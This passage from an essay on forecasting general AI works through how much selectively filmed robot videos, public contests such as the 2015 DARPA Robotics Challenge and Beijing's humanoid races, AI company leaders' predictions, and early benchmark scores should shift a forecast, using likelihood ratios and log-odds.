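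Bouchard put the chance of general AI before the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000, partly because no language model had produced a correct new idea in any academic field. AI systems have since proved major open conjectures in mathematics, so that argument no longer holds. The point about frozen skills was more accurate as a description of game programs than as a forecast of what their training methods could do elsewhere.

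A forecaster using the four questions in 2017 would also have mistakenly judged AlphaZero's method more general than AlphaGo's because it needed no human games. Language models follow the older AlphaGo recipe of imitating people first and then improving by trial and error. AlphaStar also needed human games to get started. Deep Blue was limited because people had to work out its chess knowledge and write it down for that one game. A network can learn from human examples in any field that has enough of them, so a forecaster should count hand-written knowledge against a method much more heavily than human data.

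## Robot videos and public trials: how the choice of what to show changes the evidence

A developer can't edit the score of a match against a champion. But most people know robots from short videos, and the developer decides how often to film, which take to release and where to cut. This creates a selection effect, a distortion that arises when what we see was chosen for a reason related to what we want to know. As a result, a video can be almost worthless as evidence of reliability even if every frame is genuine.

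### The best of twenty takes

Take a robot that manages to fold a towel one time in five. Its developer films 20 attempts and publishes the best. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one good take is

$$1-(1-0.2)^{20} \approx 0.99$$

If a developer films many attempts and shows only the best, a robot that succeeds 20% of the time is almost as certain to produce a good take as one that succeeds 95% of the time. The video then favours the more reliable robot by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.01. If the developer instead announces a single trial in advance and lets people watch, a success favours the more reliable robot by a ratio of 0.95/0.2 = 4.75.

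The table describes a viewer who starts with a 20% probability that the robot is the reliable one, knows how many takes the developer filmed, and sees one good take.

| Takes filmed | Chance that the unreliable robot gives a good take | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the robot is reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.75 | 54% |
| 3 | 49% | 2.05 | 34% |
| 5 | 67% | 1.49 | 27% |
| 10 | 89% | 1.12 | 22% |
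| 20 | 99% | 1.01 | 20% |

Two retakes are enough to remove more than half of the rise.

A video picked from several takes is still good evidence that the robot can do the task at all. If the robot could fold a towel only once in a thousand attempts, 20 takes would yield a good one about 2% of the time, so the video favours the robot that succeeds one time in five over this one by about 50 to 1. When experts thought no robot could do the task, forecasters may mainly need to know that one can.

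Cuts in a video make the problem worse. If a chore has ten steps and the robot gets each one right 80% of the time, it completes the whole chore in one go about 11% of the time. Filming a success in one continuous shot would therefore take about nine attempts on average. A developer who can cut between steps needs an average of only 1.25 tries per step.

Viewers then select again by sharing the most striking clips. China alone had more than 140 companies making humanoid robots in 2025, according to China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026). If each had a 1% chance of filming a spectacular fluke each week, at least one such clip would appear in about three weeks out of four.

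### What a developer leaves out

If a company posts many clips of its robot crossing a level floor but none of it on stairs, viewers may suspect that the robot can't climb them. In 1981 the economists Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman, working separately, showed how far such suspicion can go when a seller can cheaply prove a product's quality and can't lie about it.

Suppose robots vary in quality from 1 to 10, with each score equally common. If no developers showed their robots, viewers would assume the average, 5.5, so developers with a 6 or better would gain by showing theirs. Viewers would then know that the robots they hadn't seen score between 1 and 5, with an average of 3, so developers with a 4 or 5 would gain by showing theirs too. The same reasoning then applies to developers with a 3, and then to those with a 2. In the end, only developers with a 1 have nothing to gain, so viewers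 can infer that any robot they aren't shown scores a 1.

Real silence is weaker evidence because developers have other reasons for it. They may be keeping a new ability secret from rivals, avoiding an expensive or dangerous trial, or still partway through the research. The weight of silence depends on *d*, the chance that the developer would have shown the ability if the robot had it. A robot without the ability can't show it, so silence has a likelihood ratio of 1 − *d*. A viewer who starts with a 50% belief that the robot has the ability should drop to 9% if *d* is 0.9, but only to 41% if *d* is 0.3.

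The risk of expensive damage led two strong teams to skip most of the tasks at the rehearsal for the finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a 2015 contest for disaster robots. The organisers did not allow safety ropes, and one team feared that a fall would wreck its robot. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues' *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, co-written by members of that team, describes this fear. An onlooker might have concluded that the robots couldn't do the tasks, but one of these teams came second in the finals, and the other completed seven of the eight tasks on both days. The skipped tasks still gave some information, since Atkeson and colleagues admit that they had too little faith in their own software.

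People also seem to be too trusting when information is withheld. The economists Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin ran an experiment in which one player could reveal or hide a number and another had to guess it. The guesses about hidden numbers were too high on average. A developer can therefore gain by staying quiet about a weakness, even when in theory nobody should be fooled.

### The 2015 Robotics Challenge

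DARPA set up the contest after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident to encourage the development of robots that could work where people couldn't safely go. It held the finals in California on 5 and 6 June 2015, with $3.5 million in prizes. According to The Robot Report, an industry news site, each robot had eight tasks, which were to drive a car, get out of it, open a door and go through, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall with a power tool, move a plug from one socket to another, cross rubble and climb stairs.

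Three of the 23 teams completed all eight tasks. The winner, from the South Korean university KAIST, took about 44 minutes, and Carnegie Mellon's four-limbed CHIMP took just over 55, according to Spice's *CHIMP Completes All Disaster Response Tasks*. DARPA's *Robots Elicit Cheers, Gasps and Groans* (2015) reports that "robot after robot teetered and fell." Most of the humanoids fell over, and no two-legged robot that fell got up again.

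The robots' falls became the best-known result of the DARPA Robotics Challenge. IEEE Spectrum's compilation of them had 1.4 million views in its first month, ten times as many as DARPA's own. Popular Science published an article titled *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust* (2015).

A reel of falls is also a selection, this time of the worst moments. It shows that robots could fall but is little evidence of how often they did. With 23 teams attempting eight tasks on each of two days, there could have been up to 368 attempts. If robots had fallen in only 3% of those attempts, there would still have been about 11 falls, which is enough for a reel.

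The scores are more useful. Robohub, a robotics news site, compares the finals with DARPA's trials in December 2013, when the robots had external power and constant contact with their operators. In the trials, only three of 16 teams earned more than half the points. In the finals, 10 of 23 did, although the robots carried their own power, had one hour to finish all the tasks, and often had poor communications. Robohub also ran an article warning readers not to be misled by the falls. There were few falls to film in 2013 because ropes caught the robots.

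The robots depended heavily on human operators, who usually pointed out where the valve or the door handle was, while the software planned the movements and kept the robot balanced. The robots were not under full remote control, but none could have acted on an instruction such as "turn valve 204". Operator error was also a major cause of failure, and all of the top six teams made serious errors that led to a fall, a long delay or a failed task. Knight (2015), in *Why Robots and Humans Struggled with DARPA's Challenge*, likewise put much of the blame on the controls through which people and robots worked together.

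The contest was also a rare test of how much selective footage had misled people. Atkeson and colleagues write that roboticists had made many videos of convincing performances, but most robots did poorly "in a situation where the researchers did not control the test". Some behaviours that had worked perfectly in a laboratory failed on a supposedly identical course at a DARPA site. KAIST had trouble because the drill bit was slightly longer than the one it had practised with. Another team's robot misjudged the height of the ground by four centimetres and fell.

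Public trials involve choices too. DARPA ranked each team on the better of its two runs, which gives a robot that succeeds on one run in five a 36% chance of a good result instead of 20%. It also made some tasks easier than it had first proposed, such as by letting teams place their robots in the car before the clock started. But these rules were public, so a forecaster could allow for them, whereas companies usually don't disclose how many takes they filmed for a video.

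### Humanoid races in Beijing

In April 2025 Beijing held a half-marathon for humanoid robots alongside one for people. Caixin Global's *Beijing's Half-Marathon Robots Prove to be Also-Rans. But They'll Be Back* (2025) reports that more than 20 robots started and six finished. The fastest took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds. Operators guided most of the robots throughout the race.

As in the 2004 desert race, the number of finishers made the field look slightly worse than it was. One robot, 75 centimetres tall, paused when smoke came out of its head. An engineer said, in an account published by Fortune, that its builders had only meant it to run the first three miles.

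A year later, more than 100 teams took part. The winner finished in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, over three times as fast as the 2025 winner and about seven minutes faster than the human world record. The winning robot, built by the phone maker Honor, navigated by itself, as did about 40% of the field. One robot fell at the start line and another hit a barrier, according to the Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026).

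To penalise human help, the race organisers multiplied the times of remotely controlled robots by 1.2, according to the Beijing government's *Who is Winner?* (2026). The penalty decided the race by raising a remotely controlled Honor robot's time from 48 minutes and 19 seconds to nearly 58 minutes. Robots in the autonomous group also had some help, since the rules allowed people to intervene in four kinds of situation. Staff followed the robots in vehicles and changed their batteries, in some cases in under ten seconds.

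The World Humanoid Robot Games, held in Beijing that August, had 2,056 robots from 666 teams. The best time for 100 metres fell from 21.50 seconds in 2025 to 8.64, compared with Usain Bolt's 9.58, and the standing high jump record rose from 0.96 metres to 3.40. Yet only one team completed the 4×100-metre relay. A member of that team told Global Times (*Games close, China's humanoid robots race on*, 2026) that handing over the baton was one of the hardest parts, because large robots on a narrow track could easily collide.

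Robots also collapsed when the starting pistol fired, or ran into the safety wall because they couldn't brake. In the work events, they failed to grasp objects or misidentified them. In Yicai Global's *Robots Break Human Records But Also Suffer Epic Fails* (2026), Tang Jian, the technology chief at the centre that built the winning sprinter, rated current humanoids 60 out of 100 and said the missing 40 points were mostly a matter of stable control over long periods.

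The Games also had 21 events based on jobs, such as restocking shelves and tidying a home. Teams could use remote control in these, but it counted for only half as much as full autonomy, according to People's Daily's *A closer look at second World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026). The winner of one assembly event put in 18 screws in five minutes without human help, or about 17 seconds per screw. A person with a power screwdriver needs only a few seconds.

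Much of this coverage comes from Chinese state media, and Beijing held the half-marathon partly to promote local industry. A forecaster should therefore expect the coverage to emphasize the records, which makes the failures it reports more credible. A time such as 8.64 seconds is also hard to fake when it is set in front of a crowd and rival teams.

### When the company holds the camera

In October 2016 Tesla released a video of a Model X driving through Californian suburbs to the company's offices. According to a caption, the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons and the car was "driving itself." Elon Musk made his failed coast-to-coast forecast that month.

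In 2022, Ashok Elluswamy, who led Tesla's driver-assistance software, testified under oath about how the company made the video, as part of a lawsuit over a fatal crash. Engineers had mapped the route in three dimensions beforehand, which Tesla's customers could not do for their own journeys. Drivers had taken over during test runs. When the team tried to show the car parking itself with nobody inside, the car hit a fence in Tesla's car park. Elluswamy said the aim was to show what was possible to build rather than what customers could buy.

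The car may well have driven the filmed route as the caption claimed, so this is mostly a case of many takes on a prepared course. Going by the earlier arithmetic, the video was decent evidence that a Tesla could sometimes drive that route, but very poor evidence about any other route.

In January 2024 Musk posted a video of Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, folding a shirt. The robot was copying the movements of a remote operator, whose hand viewers spotted at the edge of the picture. Musk added that Optimus couldn't yet do this by itself. The clip still showed that the robot's arms and fingers could fold a shirt under human control, so a forecaster could reasonably have counted it as evidence about the hardware but not about AI.

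### Robots at work in late 2026

Sales figures offer another check on the videos, because they show what customers pay for. Most humanoid robots sold in 2025 were for demonstration, study or collecting data to train better robots. The market research company IDC counted more than 18,000 shipped that year, and over 85% of them went to performances, education, data collection and guided tours, according to its *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026).

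Sales have since grown very quickly. IDC counted nearly 25,000 humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026, and China accounted for 77.9% of them, according to TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026). Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 in the third quarter alone, with shops, theme parks and public spaces driving the growth, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026).

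The mix of uses is changing as well. Research and education, performances and government data-collection centres accounted for 83.8% of shipments in 2025 but 69% in the first half of 2026, according to IT之家's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026). On these figures, shipments for all other uses rose from about 2,900 in all of 2025 to about 7,700 in the first six months of 2026. A shipment shows only that somebody wanted to try a robot, and some of these trials won't lead to regular use. IDC still describes the industrial uses as exploration, but it raised its forecast of shipments in 2030 by about half, from 510,000 in April to more than 750,000 in September.

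Research papers can report a failure rate, which the videos and sales figures lack. In a November 2025 paper, the company Physical Intelligence described robot arms that made espresso for 13 hours and folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for more than two hours. Training the robots on their own attempts and on people's corrections roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks. The company chose the tasks and ran the tests itself, but a long run with a measured failure rate is still much better evidence than a one-minute video of perfect folding.

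### Whether the falls mattered for general AI

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was fairly easy to get computers to do well on intelligence tests or at draughts, but hard to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. He thought this was because evolution had spent hundreds of millions of years refining sight and movement, while abstract reasoning evolved recently. We don't notice the mental processes behind the older skills, so they feel easy, as Mitchell warned.

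General AI involves intellectual work, which doesn't require the ability to walk. A forecaster in 2015 might therefore have given widespread robot falls a probability of 0.95 if general AI was coming within twenty years and 0.97 if it wasn't. Seeing the falls would then have barely changed a 20% forecast of general AI. For useful household humanoids within ten years, the same forecaster might have chosen 0.6 and 0.9, and the falls would have lowered a 20% forecast to 14%.

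The operators are another reason to keep the two forecasts separate. Human operators, who have general intelligence, helped every robot in the contest, and many robots still fell. Better reasoning would have prevented some of the operators' mistakes, but it wouldn't have fixed weak arms, overheating motors or a top-heavy body.

People who believed in 2015 that general intelligence could develop only through a body that senses and acts had grounds to lower their forecasts further. Events since then have counted against that belief, because language models gained their breadth without bodies while all but one of the relay teams in Beijing failed to finish the race.

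The robots' falls in 2015 should, however, have counted against an early date in forecasts of when machines will do all human work, including nursing and plumbing. The limits of robot bodies could delay that by years after general AI arrives.

Robots are also better evidence about AI than they used to be. In 2015 the leading teams mostly kept their robots upright with equations that engineers wrote and tuned. By 2026 many developers trained robots to move by trial and error in simulation, much as DeepMind and OpenAI trained their game programs. Galbot, a Chinese company, trained its tennis-playing robot with millions of rounds of virtual practice. This method seems to have worked sooner for running than for handling objects, perhaps because a simulator can model a foot on a track more accurately than fingers on a shirt.

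The sprint record is still weak evidence for general AI. Han Gang, a motion-control expert at the centre that built the winner, credited much of the improvement to stronger joints and better batteries. A robot that walked into an unfamiliar kitchen and worked out how to make breakfast would be much stronger evidence, even if it took an hour.

### What to ask of a video

The number of attempts matters most, and a full record of them is better evidence than either a chosen clip or a single public trial. If one robot succeeds 95% of the time and another 80%, one success in a public trial favours the better robot by a ratio of only 0.95/0.8, or about 1.2. A full record of 50 attempts, including three failures, would favour it by a ratio of about 50. Viewers should trust a video more when its makers include some failures and report how many there were.

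It helps to ask what a person did during a robot demonstration and how often, because asking only whether the robot was autonomous misses differences in the level of human control. A person might move the robot's limbs directly, point to the object it should pick up, or just stand by to take over. The 2015 operators switched between several such levels during one run.

Playback speed is easier to check, especially if a clock or a person is in the shot. At ten times normal speed, a robot that spends 20 minutes clearing a table appears to do it in two. Speeding up the video also hides pauses, when the software may be stuck or an operator may be deciding what to do next.

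The last question is whether the robot had practised in that room, with those objects. The longer drill bit and the four-centimetre error show that a small change can cause a failure. A robot that has rehearsed in one kitchen for months will probably succeed there whether or not it could cope with another. A first visit to a stranger's kitchen, with the stranger choosing the chore, is a much better test of whether it can cope with unfamiliar kitchens.

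A developer could answer all of these questions in a short caption, such as "third of four takes, no operator, normal speed, first time in this house". A caption like this takes almost no effort to write and reveals few secrets, so developers have little reason to leave it out. If a video doesn't have one, viewers can reasonably assume that the developer filmed many takes in a room familiar to the robot.

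## How much a developer's own claim should count

Most demonstrations come with a claim about what they will lead to, and the claim needs a likelihood ratio of its own.

Suppose a company would announce "general AI soon" with probability 0.9 if general AI is coming by the date in the forecast, and with probability 0.7 if it isn't. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.3, so the announcement raises a forecast of 20% to about 24%. If the company would make the announcement either way, the ratio is 1 and the forecast stays at 20%, however much the company knows.

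On the same numbers, a company's silence is stronger evidence than its claim. The company stays quiet with probability 0.1 if general AI is coming and 0.3 if it isn't, so silence lowers the forecast to 8%. If a company has promised general AI for years, dropping the promise or moving the date back deserves more attention than repeating it.

The 0.7 doesn't imply that anyone is lying. People who think general AI is a century away rarely start companies to build it, so most people who run these companies would sincerely predict that it is coming soon, whether or not they were right.

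### What raises the ratio

A claim is stronger evidence if the speaker would have been reluctant to make it had it been false. The probabilities in this table are invented, but they show how much that reluctance can matter.

| What the company does | Probability if general AI is coming by the date | Probability if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | A 20% forecast becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announces "general AI soon" | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 24% |
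| Names a year and a test that anyone can apply | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 33% |
| Spends money on that date that it can't recover | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 | 43% |
| Admits that its systems are further behind than people think | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.17 | 4% |

In the last row, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put the overall speed-up that AI gave its research and development at "well short of" a doubling, in a technical report quoted by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. This is a statement against interest, because a company that wanted only to look impressive would have preferred a bigger number. But a developer may also have a reason to report a low figure, since it may face stricter safety rules once AI speeds up its research enough.

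Precise claims are rarer than they seem, because the same people give different versions. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", able to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* calls this the only official forecast of its kind from an AI company. That same month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told an audience that such systems were two, three or "maybe four years" away, and put his confidence at 70 or 80%, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). Earlier that year, at Davos, he had simply said that AI "will" be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, as Gizmodo reported. The second version is the most useful of the three because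 it includes a probability, which lets forecasters score it.

### Simon's ten years

Herbert Simon's forecast about chess was one of four he presented to a meeting of operations researchers in 1957. He also expected a computer to discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem within ten years, and the other two forecasts were about music and psychology. His reasons, reprinted by the economics blog Conversable Economist (2020), were that one computer was designing small electric motors to customers' specifications, another played "a pretty fair game of checkers", several knew the rudiments of chess, and a machine in Illinois was composing music.

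Simon's chess prediction had a date and a clear test. He also had private knowledge, because he and his colleague Allen Newell had written some of the first AI programs, and he knew more about them than almost anyone. The prediction still came true thirty years late. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* includes the recollection of someone who knew more about chess than Simon did, and who had read about the program behind the forecast and laughed, "because I knew too much about chess".

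Simon also suffered very little for being wrong. He won the Nobel Prize in economics in 1978. In an email exchange (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), he called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Many others have made predictions like Simon's. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made between 1950 and 2012. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years away, and the predictions that had already failed followed the same pattern as the rest. Experts' dates varied about as much as non-experts'. If people predict human-level AI in "about twenty years" every decade, another such prediction should hardly change a forecast.

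Armstrong and colleagues attribute this partly to a lack of feedback. Experts judge well when they repeat a task and soon find out whether they were right, but someone forecasting twenty years ahead has neither advantage.

Case studies by Armstrong and colleagues also show how hard it is to tell which claims are good when they are made. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name, hoped that ten people could make a "significant advance" in two months on problems such as language, abstraction and self-improvement. The four of them included the designer of an important IBM computer and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. They had divided the problem sensibly and knew many of the difficulties. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that, by any reasonable standard, a reader should have trusted the organisers over Dreyfus, an outsider with no background in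 the field, yet Dreyfus was much closer to the truth about the following decades.

In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil published predictions for 2009, which Armstrong and colleagues split into 172 statements for nine volunteers to grade. Of the volunteers' verdicts, 42% were "true" or "weakly true", which is respectable given how specific many of the statements were. Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned credited him with 102 correct predictions out of 108 in one case and 127 out of 147 in another. A good record gives a person's claims more weight, but someone independent should grade the predictions.

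### Company leaders since 2025

The recent claims of AI companies have much shorter deadlines, so we can check them. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. For the most part, only company leaders had been too optimistic, and only slightly. A forecaster who heard "six months" and assumed six to 18 months would have done well.

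AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is much harsher. Of the five forecasts it had settled by September 2026, only the one that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The four misses included Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and OpenAI head Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

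These verdicts conflict less than they seem to. The ledger marks a forecast as a miss if it isn't true by its deadline, while Todd asks how late it was, so a forecast that comes true nine months late does much worse in the ledger. The ledger also collects the "loudest" predictions, which are probably worse than average, and five is a tiny sample.

Todd's result also calls for some caution. He had himself argued in early 2025 that general AI might arrive by 2030, although he rates his own forecasts as too slow. More importantly, progress was unusually fast during those 18 months, which made every optimist look good. Carmakers were just as confident when they promised driverless cars by about 2020, but progress was slower than they expected.

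### Ninety per cent of the code

Amodei made his best-known forecast at the same March 2025 event. He said that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it. A caption in Fortune (2025) omitted the "may" and said he had predicted that AI would be writing all code within a year. The omission matters for scoring because a claim that something may happen can hardly turn out to be false, which is also why such a claim deserves little weight.

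Whether the first half of the forecast was false depends on whose code he meant. If he meant everyone's, it missed by a wide margin. Fortune (2026) cites a study that estimated that AI wrote about 29% of Python functions in the United States on the code-sharing site GitHub.

If he meant Anthropic's own code, his forecast was too early rather than wrong. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, written seven months after the forecast, estimated that AI was writing about half of the code merged into the company's shared codebase. It predicted that reaching 90% would take 9 to 15 months from the forecast. In January 2026 an Anthropic spokesperson gave a company-wide range of 70 to 90%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026, 14 months after the forecast, Claude was writing more than 80% of merged code, and describes that count as conservative.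 The change he expected in three to six months took something like 14, which is within the range that Todd's rule allows.

Amodei's own account of the result was more generous and, as with Kurzweil, it was worth having someone else assess the prediction. In autumn 2025 he said the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When his interviewer asked whether he meant all the code, he said it was true "on many teams". A few months later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that it had happened "at least at some places".

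Redwood Research also tried to estimate how much the miss should count against Amodei. It read his forecast as giving a 65% chance of success within six months, and so a 35% chance of failure. A sceptic who put the chance of failure at, say, 80% would have given the actual outcome about 2.3 times as much probability (0.8/0.35). One miss therefore roughly doubles the odds that the sceptic is the better guide to this subject. That is a reason to give the sceptic more weight next time, but not to ignore Amodei.

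He also told Patel that the 90% was "a very weak criterion", because people had wrongly heard it as a claim that companies would need 90% fewer programmers. He's right that it's weak, since AI can write a lot of code of little value. Redwood Research guessed that even a true 90% would less than double an engineer's productivity. So even a forecaster who fully accepted the claim should have changed their forecast of general AI only modestly.

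### Schmidt and Marcus on mathematics

In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, wrote that it was "reasonable to predict" specialised AI "savants" in every field within five years (Smith, 2025, *Ex-Google CEO says superintelligence is tech's holy grail*). Todd credits him as one of the few people who also predicted that month that AI would solve important open problems in mathematics. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, called the forecast "pure fantasy".

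One year later, on the day of the World Cup final, an AI model resolved a problem that had been open since 1939, and mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning (Roytburg, 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*). In August, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* still judged AI models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". In September, according to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar reward, although formal validation could take several years. By October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. In a survey that Todd cites, the median AI researcher had expected to wait until about 2054.

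Schmidt was right about mathematics, but that doesn't mean his word should have persuaded anyone in 2025. Three months earlier he had predicted that AI would replace most programmers within a year (Straight Arrow News, *Former Google CEO predicts AI will replace most programmers in a year*), and in October 2026 Todd still saw no large effect on employment. Suppose a listener gave the mathematics forecast a 5% chance of being true, and thought Schmidt had an 80% chance of making it if it was true and a 50% chance if it wasn't. Hearing the forecast from Schmidt would have raised the listener's estimate only to about 8%.

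Marcus therefore had good reason to discount the speaker, but he was wrong to give the outcome almost no probability. He gave no number, but if "pure fantasy" meant 1%, Todd's 7% forecast for a similar result was seven times as high, and Todd calls his own forecast "woefully off".

Marcus has since argued that success on mathematics problems, where answers are easy to check, needn't carry over to anything else. This objection is better because it concerns the method rather than the speaker, and it resembles the earlier point about game programs that depend on a simulator. He goes too far in adding that there is "not a shred of evidence" for any carry-over. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic already sees a good deal of it, a claim that outsiders struggle to check.

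### Motives and inside knowledge

The main argument for discounting leaders' claims is that they have financial reasons to make them. Training a leading model is so expensive that companies need investors who expect enormous returns. Companies also compete for a small number of researchers, many of whom want to work wherever general AI will come first, so a company that predicts it for 2035 while its rivals predict 2027 seems to be admitting that it won't be first. Redwood Research adds that leaders who have made a forecast have a motive to suggest that it came true.

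All of this makes leaders more likely to make a claim even when it's false, which pushes the likelihood ratio towards 1. It doesn't push the ratio below 1, so it is a reason to ignore what leaders say rather than to believe the opposite.

A developer's claims are still useful evidence, because its leaders see systems before the public does and know how much computing power they have ordered for the next ones. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish goals that need only "grind", meaning hard work and resources, from goals that need a new insight, and consider the first kind much easier to predict. When progress comes from training larger models for longer, the people who buy the chips have an advantage in forecasting it.

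That advantage is probably limited. An unreleased model shows its developer what the public will see in a few months, but it is much weaker evidence about the next decade. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that developers don't truly know what a model can do until they release it to a million people.

Agreement among leaders also adds less evidence than it seems to. If five of them independently made a claim with a likelihood ratio of 1.3, their claims would together raise a 20% forecast to 47%. But they read the same results, hire each other's staff and worry about the same investors. Schmidt presented his April forecast as what "we believe, as an industry". If the other four are only repeating the first, the forecast should rise only to 24%.

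Forecasters can adjust for these claims by lengthening the predicted timelines. If Todd's factor of one to three also held for longer forecasts, which nobody has shown, Anthropic's "late 2026 or early 2027" would mean some time between late 2026 and early 2031.

Forecasters can also look at claims that a developer has more reason to get right. In 2025 Anthropic projected revenue of $34.5 billion for 2027, a figure meant for investors, who can punish a company for exaggerating. By September 2026 it was earning at a rate of around $65 billion a year, according to Todd. Anthropic had therefore greatly underestimated its revenue, even though its forecast about code was too early.

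### When the claim is absurd

People who have heard too many inflated claims often make the opposite mistake of treating the inflation as a sign that the technology will fail. In *Nobel Prizes and The AI Hype Hall of Fame*, Marcus ridicules predictions that AI would soon do Nobel-level science. He also gives reasons for doubt, including that AI still failed at simple river-crossing puzzles and that nobody had reliably solved driving. Those reasons were evidence, whatever their weight, but the silliness of the predictions wasn't, because people also make silly predictions about technologies that succeed.

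Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that general AI is coming, and then a system does badly in a public test. If that result is 0.8 times as likely when general AI is coming as when it isn't, the forecast falls to 17%. The developer then announces that general AI will arrive within a year. If the probability of that announcement was 0.9 whether or not general AI is coming, the forecast stays at 17%.

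Perhaps developers exaggerate more when they are desperate, and are more desperate when the technology's prospects are poor. If the probability of the announcement is 0.8 when general AI is coming and 0.9 when it isn't, the forecast drops to 15%. The announcement would halve the odds only if the developer were twice as likely to make it when general AI isn't coming, which is hard to believe because developers need investors either way.

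An absurd claim is evidence about the person who makes it, so forecasters can reasonably lower their probability that this particular company will deliver its product on time. They should also put less trust in evidence that only the company can supply, such as a video with an unknown number of takes. But a forecaster who stops trusting a video should only undo the increase it caused. If the video had raised a forecast from 20% to 30%, the forecast should return to 20%, and there is no reason to go lower.

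Congress, for example, set a goal alongside the first desert race of making a third of ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. The race by itself lowered the imaginary forecaster's estimate for driverless taxis from 30% to 27%. Congress would probably have set its goal whether or not such taxis were twenty years away, so the forecaster should stay at 27%, without raising the estimate because of the goal or lowering it because the goal was absurd.

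## Low first scores on AI tests, and what forecasters made of them

Forecasters can check developers' promises against benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems that researchers use to score successive AI systems. The best systems usually do badly on a new benchmark. In March 2026 leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5% on *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of small puzzle games without instructions, although members of the public had solved every game. Less than six months later a model scored 62.7%, or 99.9% with a different test setup.

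The March scores justified almost no change in a forecast of general AI. People who design benchmarks want problems that current systems fail, since a test on which models already score 80% soon stops being useful. Suppose a first score below 1% had a probability of 0.95 whether or not general AI was coming by some date. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, so the score should not change the forecast. A forecaster learns more from the second and third scores, because they show how fast systems are improving.

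### Why 2% to 4% can be a large step

Most benchmarks contain a few easy problems, a few very hard ones and many in between. A system that improves at a steady rate solves only the easiest at first, so its score barely moves. The score climbs quickly once the system starts solving the middle group, then more slowly when only the hardest problems remain. The scores form an S-curve when plotted against time.

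The simplest S-curve is the logistic curve, on which the odds of solving a problem grow by the same factor every month. For a score *p*, those odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are their logarithm:

$$\text{log-odds} = \log_2\frac{p}{1-p}$$

On a base-2 log-odds scale, each additional unit doubles the odds. A logistic curve becomes a straight line on this scale, so a forecaster can extend it with a ruler.

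| Score | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 to 49 | −5.6 |
| 4% | 1 to 24 | −4.6 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −3.2 |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | −2.0 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 3.2 |

A rise from 2% to 4% is about one doubling, and a rise from 10% to 20% is only slightly more. A rise from 10% to 12% also adds two points, but it is less than a third of a doubling. Todd admits he did not fully appreciate this in early 2025, and gives it as one reason his forecasts from that time were too slow.

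### Extending the line for the Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human graders decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. When the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to that standard. *AI打工大排行* (新智元, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1% by July 2026.

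Imagine a forecaster in July who wants to predict the best score in November. The odds had risen from 0.0256 to 0.192, a factor of about 7.5 in eight months. Four months is half as long, so the forecaster multiplies the July odds by the square root of 7.5:

$$0.192 \times \sqrt{7.5} \approx 0.525$$

These odds correspond to a score of 34%. Extending the raw percentages in a straight line would have given 23%. Anthropic reported the actual score, 41.3%, in November 2026 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The log-odds forecast was therefore about 7 points too low, and the straight-line forecast about 18 points too low.

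Over the whole period, the odds doubled about every two and a half months. If that rate continued, the score would reach 90% in late summer 2027.

### How the line can mislead

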